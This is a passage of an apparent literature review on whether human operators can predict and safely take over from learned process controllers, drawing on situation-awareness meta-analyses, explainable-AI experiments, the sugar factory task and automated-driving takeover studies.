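Two papers from 2025 add detail but analyse the same participants, so they don't provide independent confirmation. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) compared physical signs of effort and stress in 41 of them. After adjustment for each person's starting value, pupils were about 5 to 9% smaller in the group with advice, a statistically significant difference. Pulse rate, skin temperature and the skin's electrical activity did not differ significantly.

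The researchers interpret the smaller pupils as a sign of lower mental load. But people who pay less attention to the process may also show less mental effort, so this result doesn't contradict the lower awareness scores. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the two groups looked at different parts of the screen.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) examined whether records of what operators do can predict who will deal with an alarm successfully. It also compared the groups that had no AI advice. In the cooling scenario, people with prioritized alarms were significantly less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm than people without them. So a much simpler aid seemed to help in the scenario where the learned advice made no clear difference. But this result was only moderately strong (p = 0.034) and came from one of dozens of comparisons,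 so it could be due to chance.

Abbas and colleagues had already tried to forecast operator failure with a statistical model. Each second, the model used plant readings, alarms and the operator's actions to sort the situation into one of three states. One state appeared only in runs where the operator went on to fail, often well before the failure, and the researchers reported 95.8% accuracy in the alarm flood. They decided which state meant "failure" by comparing the states with the known outcomes, so the model might be less accurate with new operators. If it also works for them, it could warn supervisors of a failing takeover based on what the operator is doing, without a prediction test.

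### Why advice differs from direct control

In the formaldehyde experiment, the plant's ordinary control system failed, and operators took over the affected part of the plant by hand. The learned program then gave them suggestions, but they still made every move themselves, so they would not have had to take over from it even if the suggestions had stopped.

When the program only gives advice, the operator also doesn't need to forecast its moves, because they can read each recommendation before carrying it out. When the program controls the valve directly, the operator sees the valve move and has to decide whether that makes sense. The experiment is therefore better evidence about relying on a learned program than about anticipating one. If people lost awareness even while carrying out every move themselves, they might lose more while only watching. The Idaho results also suggest this, but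 they come from a different process and from automation that wasn't learned.

A plant may use both arrangements in turn, as the Japanese distillation tower did. If a period of advice comes before direct control, operators could easily be tested during it by writing down the setting they expect before the recommendation appears. They would make many forecasts with little effort, though mostly in routine states.

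Power grid operators have also worked with recommendations from machine learning. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment in a replica of a grid control room at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The researchers sought people with substantial experience of contingency analysis, which is working out what would happen if a line or generator failed. Real grid operators work in teams, but the researchers studied one person at a time with the recommender because of COVID restrictions. Such experts resemble plant operators much more than students do, but this program also gave recommendations rather than controlling the grid.

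### Adding forecasts to a takeover experiment

Neither the Idaho nor the formaldehyde experiment had people forecast a learned controller's moves and then take over from it. The Nanjing trainees took over from a controller, but it was not a learned one and they made no forecasts. These experiments therefore can't show whether better prediction scores lead to safer takeovers.

Researchers could test this by adding forecasts to an experiment like the one in Idaho. At the stirred tank, they would use freeze probes to ask the operator to predict the valve's next move and the temperature in 15 minutes. The simulation would then continue with the controller still in charge, and the researchers would check the first forecast against what the controller did next. Later in the run, the cooling valve would stop responding to the controller, and the operator would have to open a backup valve by hand.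 The researchers would measure how long the tank stayed out of range and compare this with the operator's prediction score.

The freezes would have to come at ordinary moments as well as before faults. Otherwise, operators would learn that a freeze means trouble and watch more closely after each one. Some runs should have no freezes, to show whether being questioned changes how operators take over.

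Such an experiment would also need more people than the one in Idaho. With 16 participants, the correlation between prediction scores and takeover performance would have to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant. With 48, about 0.28 would be enough. Giving each person several faults would make their takeover score more reliable, but operators would expect faults after the first few. The first fault is closest to what happens in a plant, so the researchers should report its results separately.

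## Do people with better scores perform better?

People who score better on tests of what they know about a situation tend to perform better in it, but the link is weak and varies widely between studies. This evidence comes from related tests, and none of it measures how well people forecast a learned controller's moves.

### What a correlation means for one operator

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts the later performance it is meant to indicate. A prediction test at the stirred tank would have predictive validity if the operators who best predicted the valve's moves were also the best at keeping the tank in range after taking over from the controller.

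Researchers usually measure predictive validity with a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. They convert each person's test score and performance into standard deviations above or below the group's average, multiply the two numbers for each person, and average the products:

r = Σ (zₓ × zᵧ) / n

Here zₓ is a person's converted test score, zᵧ is their converted performance and n is the number of people. If people who score above average on the test usually perform above average too, most of the products are positive and so is r. If test scores and performance are unrelated, the products cancel out and r is close to zero.

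When test scores and performance have a straight-line relationship with correlation r, people who score one standard deviation above average on the test will perform, on average, r standard deviations above average. Suppose takeovers leave the tank out of range for 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. If the correlation is 0.26, operators who score one standard deviation above average would leave it out of range for about 9 minutes on average. This advantage is small because operators with the same test score would still differ by several minutes.

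### Awareness and performance

Much of the relevant research concerns situation awareness. In *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors combined 678 results from 77 papers that compared people's awareness with how well they did a task. The papers used ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, and the plausible range for individual results ran from −0.15 to 0.60. The researchers concluded that awareness is on average a weak guide to performance, and that improving people's awareness may not meaningfully improve their performance.

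A correlation of 0.26 is easier to judge as a percentage. If both measures follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that someone in the top half on awareness is also in the top half on performance is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.26, this gives about 58%, compared with 50% for a test unrelated to performance. The ends of the plausible range give 45% and 70%. Suppose a plant has 40 operators and picks the 20 with the best scores to supervise a learned controller. With a correlation of 0.26, about 12 of them would be among the 20 best at takeover, compared with an average of 10 if the plant picked at random.

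The results varied more than chance differences between samples could explain, so a plant cannot assume that the correlation for its own test is close to the average of 0.26. It would have to check, which is difficult because researchers would need about 114 operators, more than many plants employ, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

These studies also measured how well people noticed and understood the current situation, not just how well they forecast, and the forecasts were usually of the process rather than the automation. The figure of 0.26 is therefore not an estimate for prediction tests. Forecasts of the controller could predict takeover performance better or worse than general awareness does.

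### A dispute about which results to count

Endsley (2021), who developed SAGAT, came to a more favourable conclusion after reviewing 243 studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. SAGAT and SPAM, the two ways of questioning operators during a run, predicted performance equally well. Awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies that used objective measures, with an average correlation of 0.46. By the formula above, someone in the top half on awareness would be in the top half on performance about 65% of the time.

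Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues objected to how Endsley had calculated these figures in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), which came out shortly before the print version of Endsley's paper. Endsley gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, so a paper with one such correlation out of ten got the same mark as a paper with ten. The average of 0.46 also included only correlations that were significant or close to it.

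This selection has a large effect when studies are small. The papers that Bakdash and colleagues re-examined had a median of 24 participants. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on the one-sided test Endsley used, and about 0.27 to be close to significant. Weaker correlations from studies of that size would be left out of the average.

The 89% is less impressive than it looks for a similar reason. The papers typically reported three correlations each. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant in a single comparison. In at least one of three independent comparisons, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%. Most papers would therefore count as predictive even if the link were modest.

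Bakdash and colleagues then averaged all 241 correlations, 124 of them not significant, from 38 of the papers Endsley had used. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 92% of the correlations were below 0.46. Even 0.29 may be too high, since the original researchers in 14 of the papers did not fully report 139 other links they had tested, usually because those links were not significant. Bakdash and colleagues did not do a new literature search, and they kept ten papers that had wrongly treated repeated measurements of the same people as measurements of different people.

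Endsley's reason for the selection was that not every kind of awareness should matter to every kind of performance. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, made the same point against the later meta-analysis while defending their field from broader criticism. The point has some merit. Knowing the concentration of unreacted feed in the tank should help an operator prevent overheating, but it won't help them answer a colleague's call more quickly. If half of all comparisons were irrelevant in this way, with a correlation of zero, and the other half had a correlation of 0.52, the average would be 0.26.

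But researchers have to decide which comparisons are relevant before they see the results. Otherwise, they can dismiss any missing link as irrelevant, and no result could count against the theory. Endsley and Sasangohar repeated the figure of 0.46 without answering this objection. The average of 0.26 to 0.29 is therefore a more sensible starting point for a test that nobody has checked against takeover. A test that closely matches what the operator has to do might well exceed that average.

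| Estimate | Correlation | Chance that someone in the top half on awareness is in the top half on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bakdash, low end of plausible range | −0.15 | 45% |
| Bakdash, average | 0.26 | 58% |
| Bakdash and colleagues, all results in 38 papers | 0.29 | 59% |
| Endsley, significant and nearly significant results | 0.46 | 65% |
| Bakdash, high end of plausible range | 0.60 | 70% |

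Two reviews from 2026 have not settled the dispute. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 265 results from 87 studies and found a moderate positive link between awareness and task performance. Researchers usually call a correlation of around 0.3 moderate, so this finding fits the lower estimates better than Endsley's. Many of the 265 results concerned what affects awareness, such as the type of task, rather than its outcomes.

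*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) combines 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 ways of measuring awareness. It recommends SAGAT as the best current practice, but notes that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. It also cites a review of sports research in which SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, possibly because physical ability matters a lot in sport. Manual skill could also weaken the link between scores and performance in a control room.

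According to the same review, correlations can also be weak because the tests are unreliable. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Unreliable measurement makes a real correlation look smaller. If a test has a reliability of 0.5 and correlates at 0.26 with performance, then what the test is meant to measure would correlate with performance at 0.26/√0.5, or about 0.37. This is encouraging for the theory that awareness matters, but it doesn't help a plant manager, who has to judge operators by their actual scores. A longer test would help, as long as the questions are hard enough. In the Idaho experiment, average scores were close to the maximum, which left very little variation between people to correlate with their performance.

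### Forecasting an AI's answers and deciding with its help

Researchers often cite an experiment from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) against prediction tests. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients in each meal, and was right 75% of the time.

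One group of 183 online participants predicted the AI's decisions. They saw the true fat content and an explanation from the AI. For half the meals, the explanation was four pictures of meals the AI treated as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

A separate group of 102 people made the decisions themselves, without seeing the true fat content. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 had no help from the AI.

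| | Forecasting the AI's answers | Deciding with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either kind | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

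Preference and trust most clearly failed to carry over between the two tasks, since people preferred and trusted one kind of explanation more when forecasting the AI's decisions and the other more when making their own. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either task. People forecast the AI's mistakes equally badly with both kinds, but those making decisions rejected its wrong recommendations significantly more often when they saw similar meals. A designer who relied on the forecasting test would have missed this advantage, the one that matters most to someone supervising an AI.

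Participants also forecast the AI's answers poorly, getting 64% right. They saw the true fat content and the AI was right 75% of the time, so they would have scored 75% by always forecasting the true answer. Because people did so badly, this test may not be a fair example of what forecasting tests can show.

More importantly, different people did the two tasks, so Buçinca and colleagues could not check whether someone who forecasts well also decides well. Their results compare two explanations, so they matter to a plant that uses a prediction test to choose between two displays. The display that produces better forecasts might not lead to better decisions. RACCER's explanations also improved people's forecasts but not their choice of agent. The food experiment is much less useful to a plant that wants to know which operators are ready to supervise a controller.

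The researchers think the tasks gave different results because forecasting forces people to study the AI's explanation, while people making decisions can ignore it. A small follow-up offers some support. Eleven people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people in the forecasting task had. Speaking may have made them study the explanations more closely. An operator could likewise understand a controller well enough to pass a test but make little use of that understanding on a busy shift.

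The experiment also shows how an accurate idea of what an AI is doing can help. People who got recommendations with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who got recommendations alone and 46% for those without the AI. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the pictures could see the mistake and reject the answer. But people who got explanations would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation, because they rejected about as many correct recommendations as they fixed wrong ones.

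### Controlling a process without being able to forecast it

Older experiments on process control avoid one weakness of the food study, because the same people both controlled a process and answered questions about it. The best-known task is a simulated sugar factory, which Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, describe in detail. A person chooses how many workers to hire on each turn and tries to keep production at 9,000 tons. The factory follows a rule that the person does not know:

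Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Pₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the number of workers in hundreds, and Pₜ₋₁ is the previous output. If the factory made 6,000 tons last time and the person hires 800 workers, it will make 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons. Output always stays between 1,000 and 12,000 tons, and on about two thirds of turns it randomly rises or falls by 1,000. Because of this, the researchers count anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as on target.

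Afterwards, people forecast what the factory would do next. For example, they might be told that output is 6,000 tons and the next workforce will be 900, for which the rule gives 12,000 tons. They were predicting how a process responds to their own actions, which an operator needs to know to run the tank by hand. Forecasting of this kind ought to be closely related to control.

*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) found that people who were better at answering questions about a system were not better at controlling it. Practice significantly improved people's control but not their answers, while verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Of ten correlations between control and answers, nine were negative, with an average of −0.31, so people who controlled the system better tended to answer worse.

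Berry and Broadbent's results helped persuade psychologists that people learn such tasks in two separate ways, one of which they cannot put into words. Buchner and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. People who control the factory well keep it near the target, so they see fewer other situations, and can answer fewer questions about them, than people who control it badly.

In a test of this question, 38 students had two rounds of 30 turns. In the second round, students who spent more turns on target tended to have seen fewer different situations (r = −0.40), and those who had seen more situations tended to answer more questions correctly (r = 0.37). The correlation between turns on target and correct answers was slightly negative (r = −0.10) but not statistically significant.

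The same could happen at the tank. An operator who always keeps the tank close to 80 degrees will rarely see how it behaves at 74. Anyone who watches a learned controller that works well will rarely see this either.

However, people who see more situations can still learn less from them. In a second experiment with 81 students, half had to reach a different production target in each of three rounds. They saw more situations than students who kept the same target (39.5 against 31.1 on average), yet answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7) and were on target less often in the last round. Buchner and colleagues suggest that these students saw too many situations too few times to remember them. Trainers who show operators many simulated faults may need to repeat each one.

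### When knowledge and control go together

Knowing how a process works can still help people control it. In the sugar factory task, Berry and Broadbent found that instruction improved control when people also had to think aloud while they worked. Thinking aloud without instruction had no effect. Thinking aloud may have made people apply what they had been told, much as it may have made people study the AI's explanations of meals.

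The link between question scores and control performance also seems to depend on how far someone has got in learning the task. Buchner and colleagues expected complete beginners to do badly at both controlling the factory and answering questions, and people who had worked out the factory's rule to do well at both. They expected a negative link only among people in between. For the people who had worked out the rule, they cite Sanderson's *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance* (1989), which reports four experiments on when knowledge and skill go together and when they don't.

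A statistical analysis of the 38 students divided them in roughly this way. Control and answers had a correlation of 0.61 among the 10 students at the extremes and −0.73 among the other 28. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the analysis used the same two measures to sort the students into groups. If the general pattern holds, a prediction test would work best in a group that includes both novices and experts. But a plant would more often want to test qualified operators with similar experience, among whom the link could be much weaker.

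People can also control a system well without understanding it. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 people who hired 900 workers on every turn, whatever the factory was doing. These simulated people were on target in an average of 10.3 of 30 turns, compared with 7.6 for the real students in the first round and about 9 in the second. A takeover score therefore needs a baseline, just as a prediction score does. If an operator could keep the tank safe by opening the cooling valve fully and leaving it there, a safe result would reveal little about what they knew.

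In their review *Implicit learning*, Dienes and Berry (1997) argue that skill people cannot explain often transfers poorly to related tasks. They also describe critics' requirement that, in experiments like Berry and Broadbent's, a test of knowledge must cover exactly the knowledge that produced the performance. Most of the sugar factory questions failed this requirement because they asked about situations that people who controlled the factory well had never met. A test that asks for the controller's next valve move could also fail it if a safe takeover depends mainly on knowing how quickly the tank cools.

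Research on training for faults raises the same problem. In *Process*, Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990) describe a simulated water and alcohol distillation column built for such research. Citing earlier experiments on simpler simulators, they report that traditional operator training seems to spend too much time on the theory of how a system works, and that trainers should teach procedures for dealing with faults instead. They divide fault handling into detection, diagnosis and compensation. A test of how well operators forecast a controller is mainly relevant to detection.

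## What happens at takeover when the expected behaviour stops?

Most controlled takeover experiments involve cars. In a typical one, described in *Highly automated driving*, a simulated car drives itself until it meets a situation it can't manage. It then shows a message and plays a sound, and the driver has eight seconds to take over by pressing a pedal, turning the steering wheel or pushing a button. In other experiments the car gives no warning, so drivers have to notice that it isn't going to act. An operator is in the same position when a learned controller goes wrong without setting off an alarm.

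### What counts as a good takeover

Takeover time usually means the time from the takeover request until the driver first steers or brakes deliberately. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no single figure that fits all situations. In one earlier analysis it cites, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the average, so a car that allows only the average time gives them too little.

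Researchers also measure how well people drive once they have taken over. A common measure is time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Its lowest value shows how close the driver came to a crash. A rough equivalent for the stirred tank is the time left before it reaches the automatic trip at 90 degrees. A tank at 84 degrees that is warming by half a degree a minute has 12 minutes left.

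| Measure in a car | What it captures | Equivalent at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first deliberate steering or braking | Speed of response | Time to the operator's first valve move |
| Lowest time to collision | How narrow the escape was | Lowest time to the trip |
| Sharpest steering, hardest braking | How abrupt the correction was | Largest valve move, and how far the temperature then swings past 80 degrees |
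| Collision | Failure to avoid the hazard | Automatic trip |

Someone can take over quickly and still respond badly. A driver who brakes hard the moment the request sounds has a short takeover time, but the car behind may hit them. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with very little time tend to respond quickly and badly. Similarly, an operator who opens the cooling valve fully at the first alarm may chill the tank so much that the reaction slows and unreacted feed builds up.

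Danger can also keep growing after a prompt takeover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings of takeovers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still gaining on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because braking takes time to work and nobody knows what the automation would have done. But the results show that researchers have to keep measuring after the person takes control. At the tank, they would have to measure for much longer, because cooling takes minutes to have an effect.

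### Thirty quiet minutes, then an obstacle

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a car that has driven almost perfectly meets something it can't handle. Their 106 drivers were Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. On a test track in Sweden, each driver supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h.

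After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the driver about three seconds before reaching it. The obstacle had also been visible for a few seconds on a bend shortly before, until the car in front hid it again.

| Experiment | Drivers | Instruction | Reminders | Did the car brake for the obstacle? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
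| 1 | 30 | Brief: the car can drive itself, but supervise it | None | Yes | 6 steered away |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duties | To watch the road | No | 5 hit the obstacle |
| 3 | 60 | 30-minute class with videos of risky situations | To watch the road; for half, also to hold the wheel | No | 16 hit the obstacle |

Without reminders, many drivers in the first experiment stopped paying attention. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car began to brake. The others might still have avoided a crash without the braking, because it began two seconds before the car would have reached the obstacle, and at least half of the drivers in the third experiment steered with less than two seconds left.

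In the second experiment, the car also drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the garbage bag, so experiencing one failure did not prepare every driver for a different one.

In the third experiment's class, drivers were told explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Most took the class between a day and two weeks before the test, and 16 of the 60 still crashed. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't help either, as 9 of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with 7 of the other 30.

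In the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39%. Every group that met an obstacle the car ignored had first received detailed instructions, so the manual and the class may have prevented some crashes, though not all.

Victor and colleagues stress that the drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle. Nearly everyone was watching the road in the last two seconds, but in the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash.

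### How the researchers worked out what drivers expected

Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had wrongly predicted what the car would do. They inferred the drivers' expectations from what they said afterwards, without giving them a prediction test. Each driver rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Interviewers then asked whether they had felt an impulse to act and when they had realized that they needed to. Drivers who crashed rated their trust at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. One driver said they had done nothing "because I trusted the car".

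Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined the same 76 drivers more closely. None of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed, whereas 21 of the 46 with high trust did. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

The videos provide evidence that doesn't depend on drivers' memories. Drivers with high and low trust first looked surprised at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver steered 1.9 seconds before the obstacle and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. High-trust drivers may have seen the problem but waited for the car to respond. However, among the drivers who avoided the obstacle, those with high trust steered only slightly later than those with low trust. The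 large overall difference therefore comes mainly from the drivers who crashed, about half of whom never steered.

Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2018), in *Great expectations*, offer a theory that could explain such a delay. In their theory, a driver constantly predicts what they are about to see and acts when the prediction fails. A driver following another car expects it to keep looking the same size, and brakes if it starts to look bigger. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who expects the automation to brake will let the obstacle look bigger still before acting. An operator who expects the controller to correct a warming tank might likewise let it get hotter before stepping in.

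The trust ratings are still weak evidence of what drivers expected at the time. Pipkorn and colleagues warn that the outcome may have influenced the answers. Drivers who have just hit a garbage bag have an obvious reason to say they trusted the car, while those who steered around it may forget how much they had trusted it.

Other explanations could account for some crashes. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed the obstacle until the car in front swerved. Their eyes had been pointing towards it earlier, so they may have looked at it without noticing it. Some drivers said that this was a controlled test and that a collision probably wouldn't be dangerous. These drivers may have had accurate expectations about the car but relied on the researchers to keep them safe.

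Nobody can tell whether the drivers who crashed had forgotten the class, had never believed it, or knew that the car ignored obstacles and still waited for it to act. A short prediction test before the drive would have helped to separate these explanations. An operator who knew a controller's limits could get full marks on a written prediction test and still wait too long to take over.

Drivers' behaviour during the 30 quiet minutes also gave some warning of a crash. Pipkorn and colleagues report that *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) linked three patterns to a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, staring at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road too little. The researchers identified these patterns when they already knew which drivers had crashed, so the patterns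 need testing on new drivers.

### When accurate expectations help

Researchers can also change what people expect and see whether their takeovers change. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin did this with 96 drivers in Virginia in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (2021), a study for the US road safety agency. They set the car's automatic steering to high or low ability and trained each driver to expect one or the other. The training was therefore accurate for some drivers and overstated or understated the car's ability for others.

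All the participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes had to text or watch a video. Midway through the track session, the car either left its lane or suddenly came up behind a slow vehicle. Neither the training nor the car's real ability affected how quickly drivers responded. But on public roads, drivers who had been told in training that the car could do more were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, regardless of its real ability.

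The training changed how people supervised the car, but the experiment detected no effect on how fast they reacted. It could easily have missed a moderate effect, because each combination of training, ability and surprise had only 12 drivers on average. The drive on public roads may also have corrected some false expectations before the test. After the surprise, drivers in all groups spent more time with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, even though their trust ratings remained high.

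Accurate expectations did seem to help in an earlier experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019), which Pipkorn and colleagues describe. Some drivers used adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes when the car in front brakes. Others used ordinary cruise control, which never does. When the adaptive system failed without warning, its drivers braked later than those with ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves. The drivers with ordinary cruise control were also used to braking, so practice could explain part of the difference.

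Operators can predict a system that never brakes much more easily than one that brakes for some obstacles and not others. A learned controller is usually more like the second. Operators can easily remember that a controller never responds to gas consumption, but may find it much harder to remember which combinations of temperature and concentration it handles badly.

The low-trust drivers in Sweden may have succeeded without understanding the car any better. The car ignored every obstacle in the second and third experiments, so a driver who always distrusted it would have done well. In the first experiment, where the car did brake, the same driver would have taken over unnecessarily. A fair experiment would include some hazards that the automation handles and some that it doesn't.

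### Awareness and the quality of a takeover

Whether awareness appears to help depends on which part of the takeover researchers measure. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), 57 drivers each took over a simulated car nine times. Each time, the car requested the takeover seven seconds before it would have reached a crash scene. The researchers analysed 466 takeovers and measured awareness with eye tracking and a questionnaire after each takeover.

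They first built statistical models that predicted each measure of takeover performance from drivers' age, experience, driving style and similar facts. Then they checked how much adding awareness improved the predictions. They did the same with spare capacity, the difference between how capable drivers felt and how demanding they found the task.

| What the model predicted | Reduction in error from adding awareness | Reduction in error from adding spare capacity |
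|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9%* | 3% |
| Time to look back at the road | 10%* | 1% |
| Time to first deliberate control | 6%* | 12%* |
| Sharpest steering | 3% | 10%* |
| Hardest braking | 3% | 13%* |
| Lowest time to collision | None | 3% |

\* Statistically significant.

Awareness helped predict how quickly drivers pressed the button and looked up, but not how smoothly they drove afterwards or how close they came to a collision. If researchers checked a prediction test only against response times, they might wrongly conclude that it also predicted safety. The average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance may hide similar differences between performance measures.

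The questionnaire also covered projection, or how well drivers could anticipate the steps needed to regain control safely. Of the awareness questions, this one comes closest to a forecast. Projection did not significantly predict how fast drivers pressed the button or looked at the road, but alertness and spare attention did.

However, drivers answered these questions after each takeover, so a difficult takeover could have lowered their ratings of both their awareness and their spare capacity. They were also always warned and knew what they had to do. Awareness might matter more when drivers get no warning.

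### Better in routine running, worse on failure

The driving results fit a broader pattern known as the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. The more work automation does, the better things go while it functions and the worse they go when it fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which combined 18 studies comparing different degrees of automation in process control, aviation and similar fields. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer awareness and poorer performance when the automation failed. In the Idaho experiment, full automation likewise did best around planned changes and worst after faults.

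Few of the 18 studies tested professional operators on realistic systems, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among experienced crews in a full nuclear control room simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief equipment, with a computerized system doing none of the work in one condition and increasing amounts in three others. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse and scored better on the researchers' measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

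Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues disagreed in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection was that part of the plant had failed but the automation had not. Working automation may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice.

They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off. Its awareness questions covered the importance of various plant readings, which experienced operators may know without looking at the current values. Only eight crews took part in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings suggested they did feel less involved as automation increased.

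The objection that the nuclear study tested a fault in the plant rather than in the automation seems decisive for anyone planning takeovers from a learned controller. If the feed to the tank turns cold and the controller compensates, it is helping with a disturbance, as the computerized system did in the study. If the controller responds wrongly, the operator has to take over from the system that has failed, and the study offers little reassurance about that case. The study does show, though, that a fault in the plant isn't automatically worse for operators who have more automation.

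Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also found benefits in a realistic control environment. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions to the work, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. These results need not conflict with the meta-analysis, because a disruption is different from a failure of the automation.

Much of the evidence for the trade-off comes from simplified tasks, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out. Wickens and colleagues accept this and call its relevance to complex workplaces an open question. A direct test would need experienced crews, automation that fails without warning, and measurements of both routine operation and recovery.

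### From seconds to hours

A driver who waits two seconds to see whether the car will act may hit the obstacle. Operators usually have more time. The tank's controller decides every five minutes, so an operator who wrongly expects the valve to open can see that it hasn't and still act long before the trip. An extra delay of 0.8 seconds, the difference between typical low-trust and high-trust drivers, would not matter.

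But people may wait longer when they have more time. The drivers had about three seconds after the obstacle reappeared, so the delay used up roughly a quarter of their time. An operator who lost a quarter of 40 minutes would miss two of the controller's decisions. Nobody has measured whether delays grow in this way. A slow process also lacks an obvious moment when waiting becomes unreasonable, whereas a driver can see an obstacle getting closer. At the Nanjing air separation plant, the operators let the controller continue until an alarm sounded.

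Sharing the work may help, because one operator can notice what another misses. If two operators each had a 28% chance of failing to act and their errors were independent, both would fail only about 8% of the time. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because operators on the same crew have usually had the same training and watched the same controller work well for years. A second operator adds little if both expect the controller to handle the situation.

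The greatest difference may be that an operator has to work out what is wrong. The drivers could see the obstacle and only had to steer or brake. An operator may see only a high temperature reading for the tank, which could come from a build-up of unreacted feed, a fouled cooling jacket, a faulty sensor or a bad decision by the controller. These need different responses, and the wrong one can make matters worse. An operator who expected the controller to fail would know to step in, but not what to do next. The operator may also have to run the process by hand for hours, whereas most driving experiments measure only the first few seconds of control.

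## How can a test separate understanding from familiarity?

A prediction test can separate understanding from familiarity if it uses states in which the controller's usual pattern and its actual rule lead to different forecasts. Such states are rare in normal running, so a test drawn from an ordinary week of plant records will contain few of them. Operators also rarely see them, so even years of exposure may teach only routine behaviour.

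### How exceptions drop out of memory

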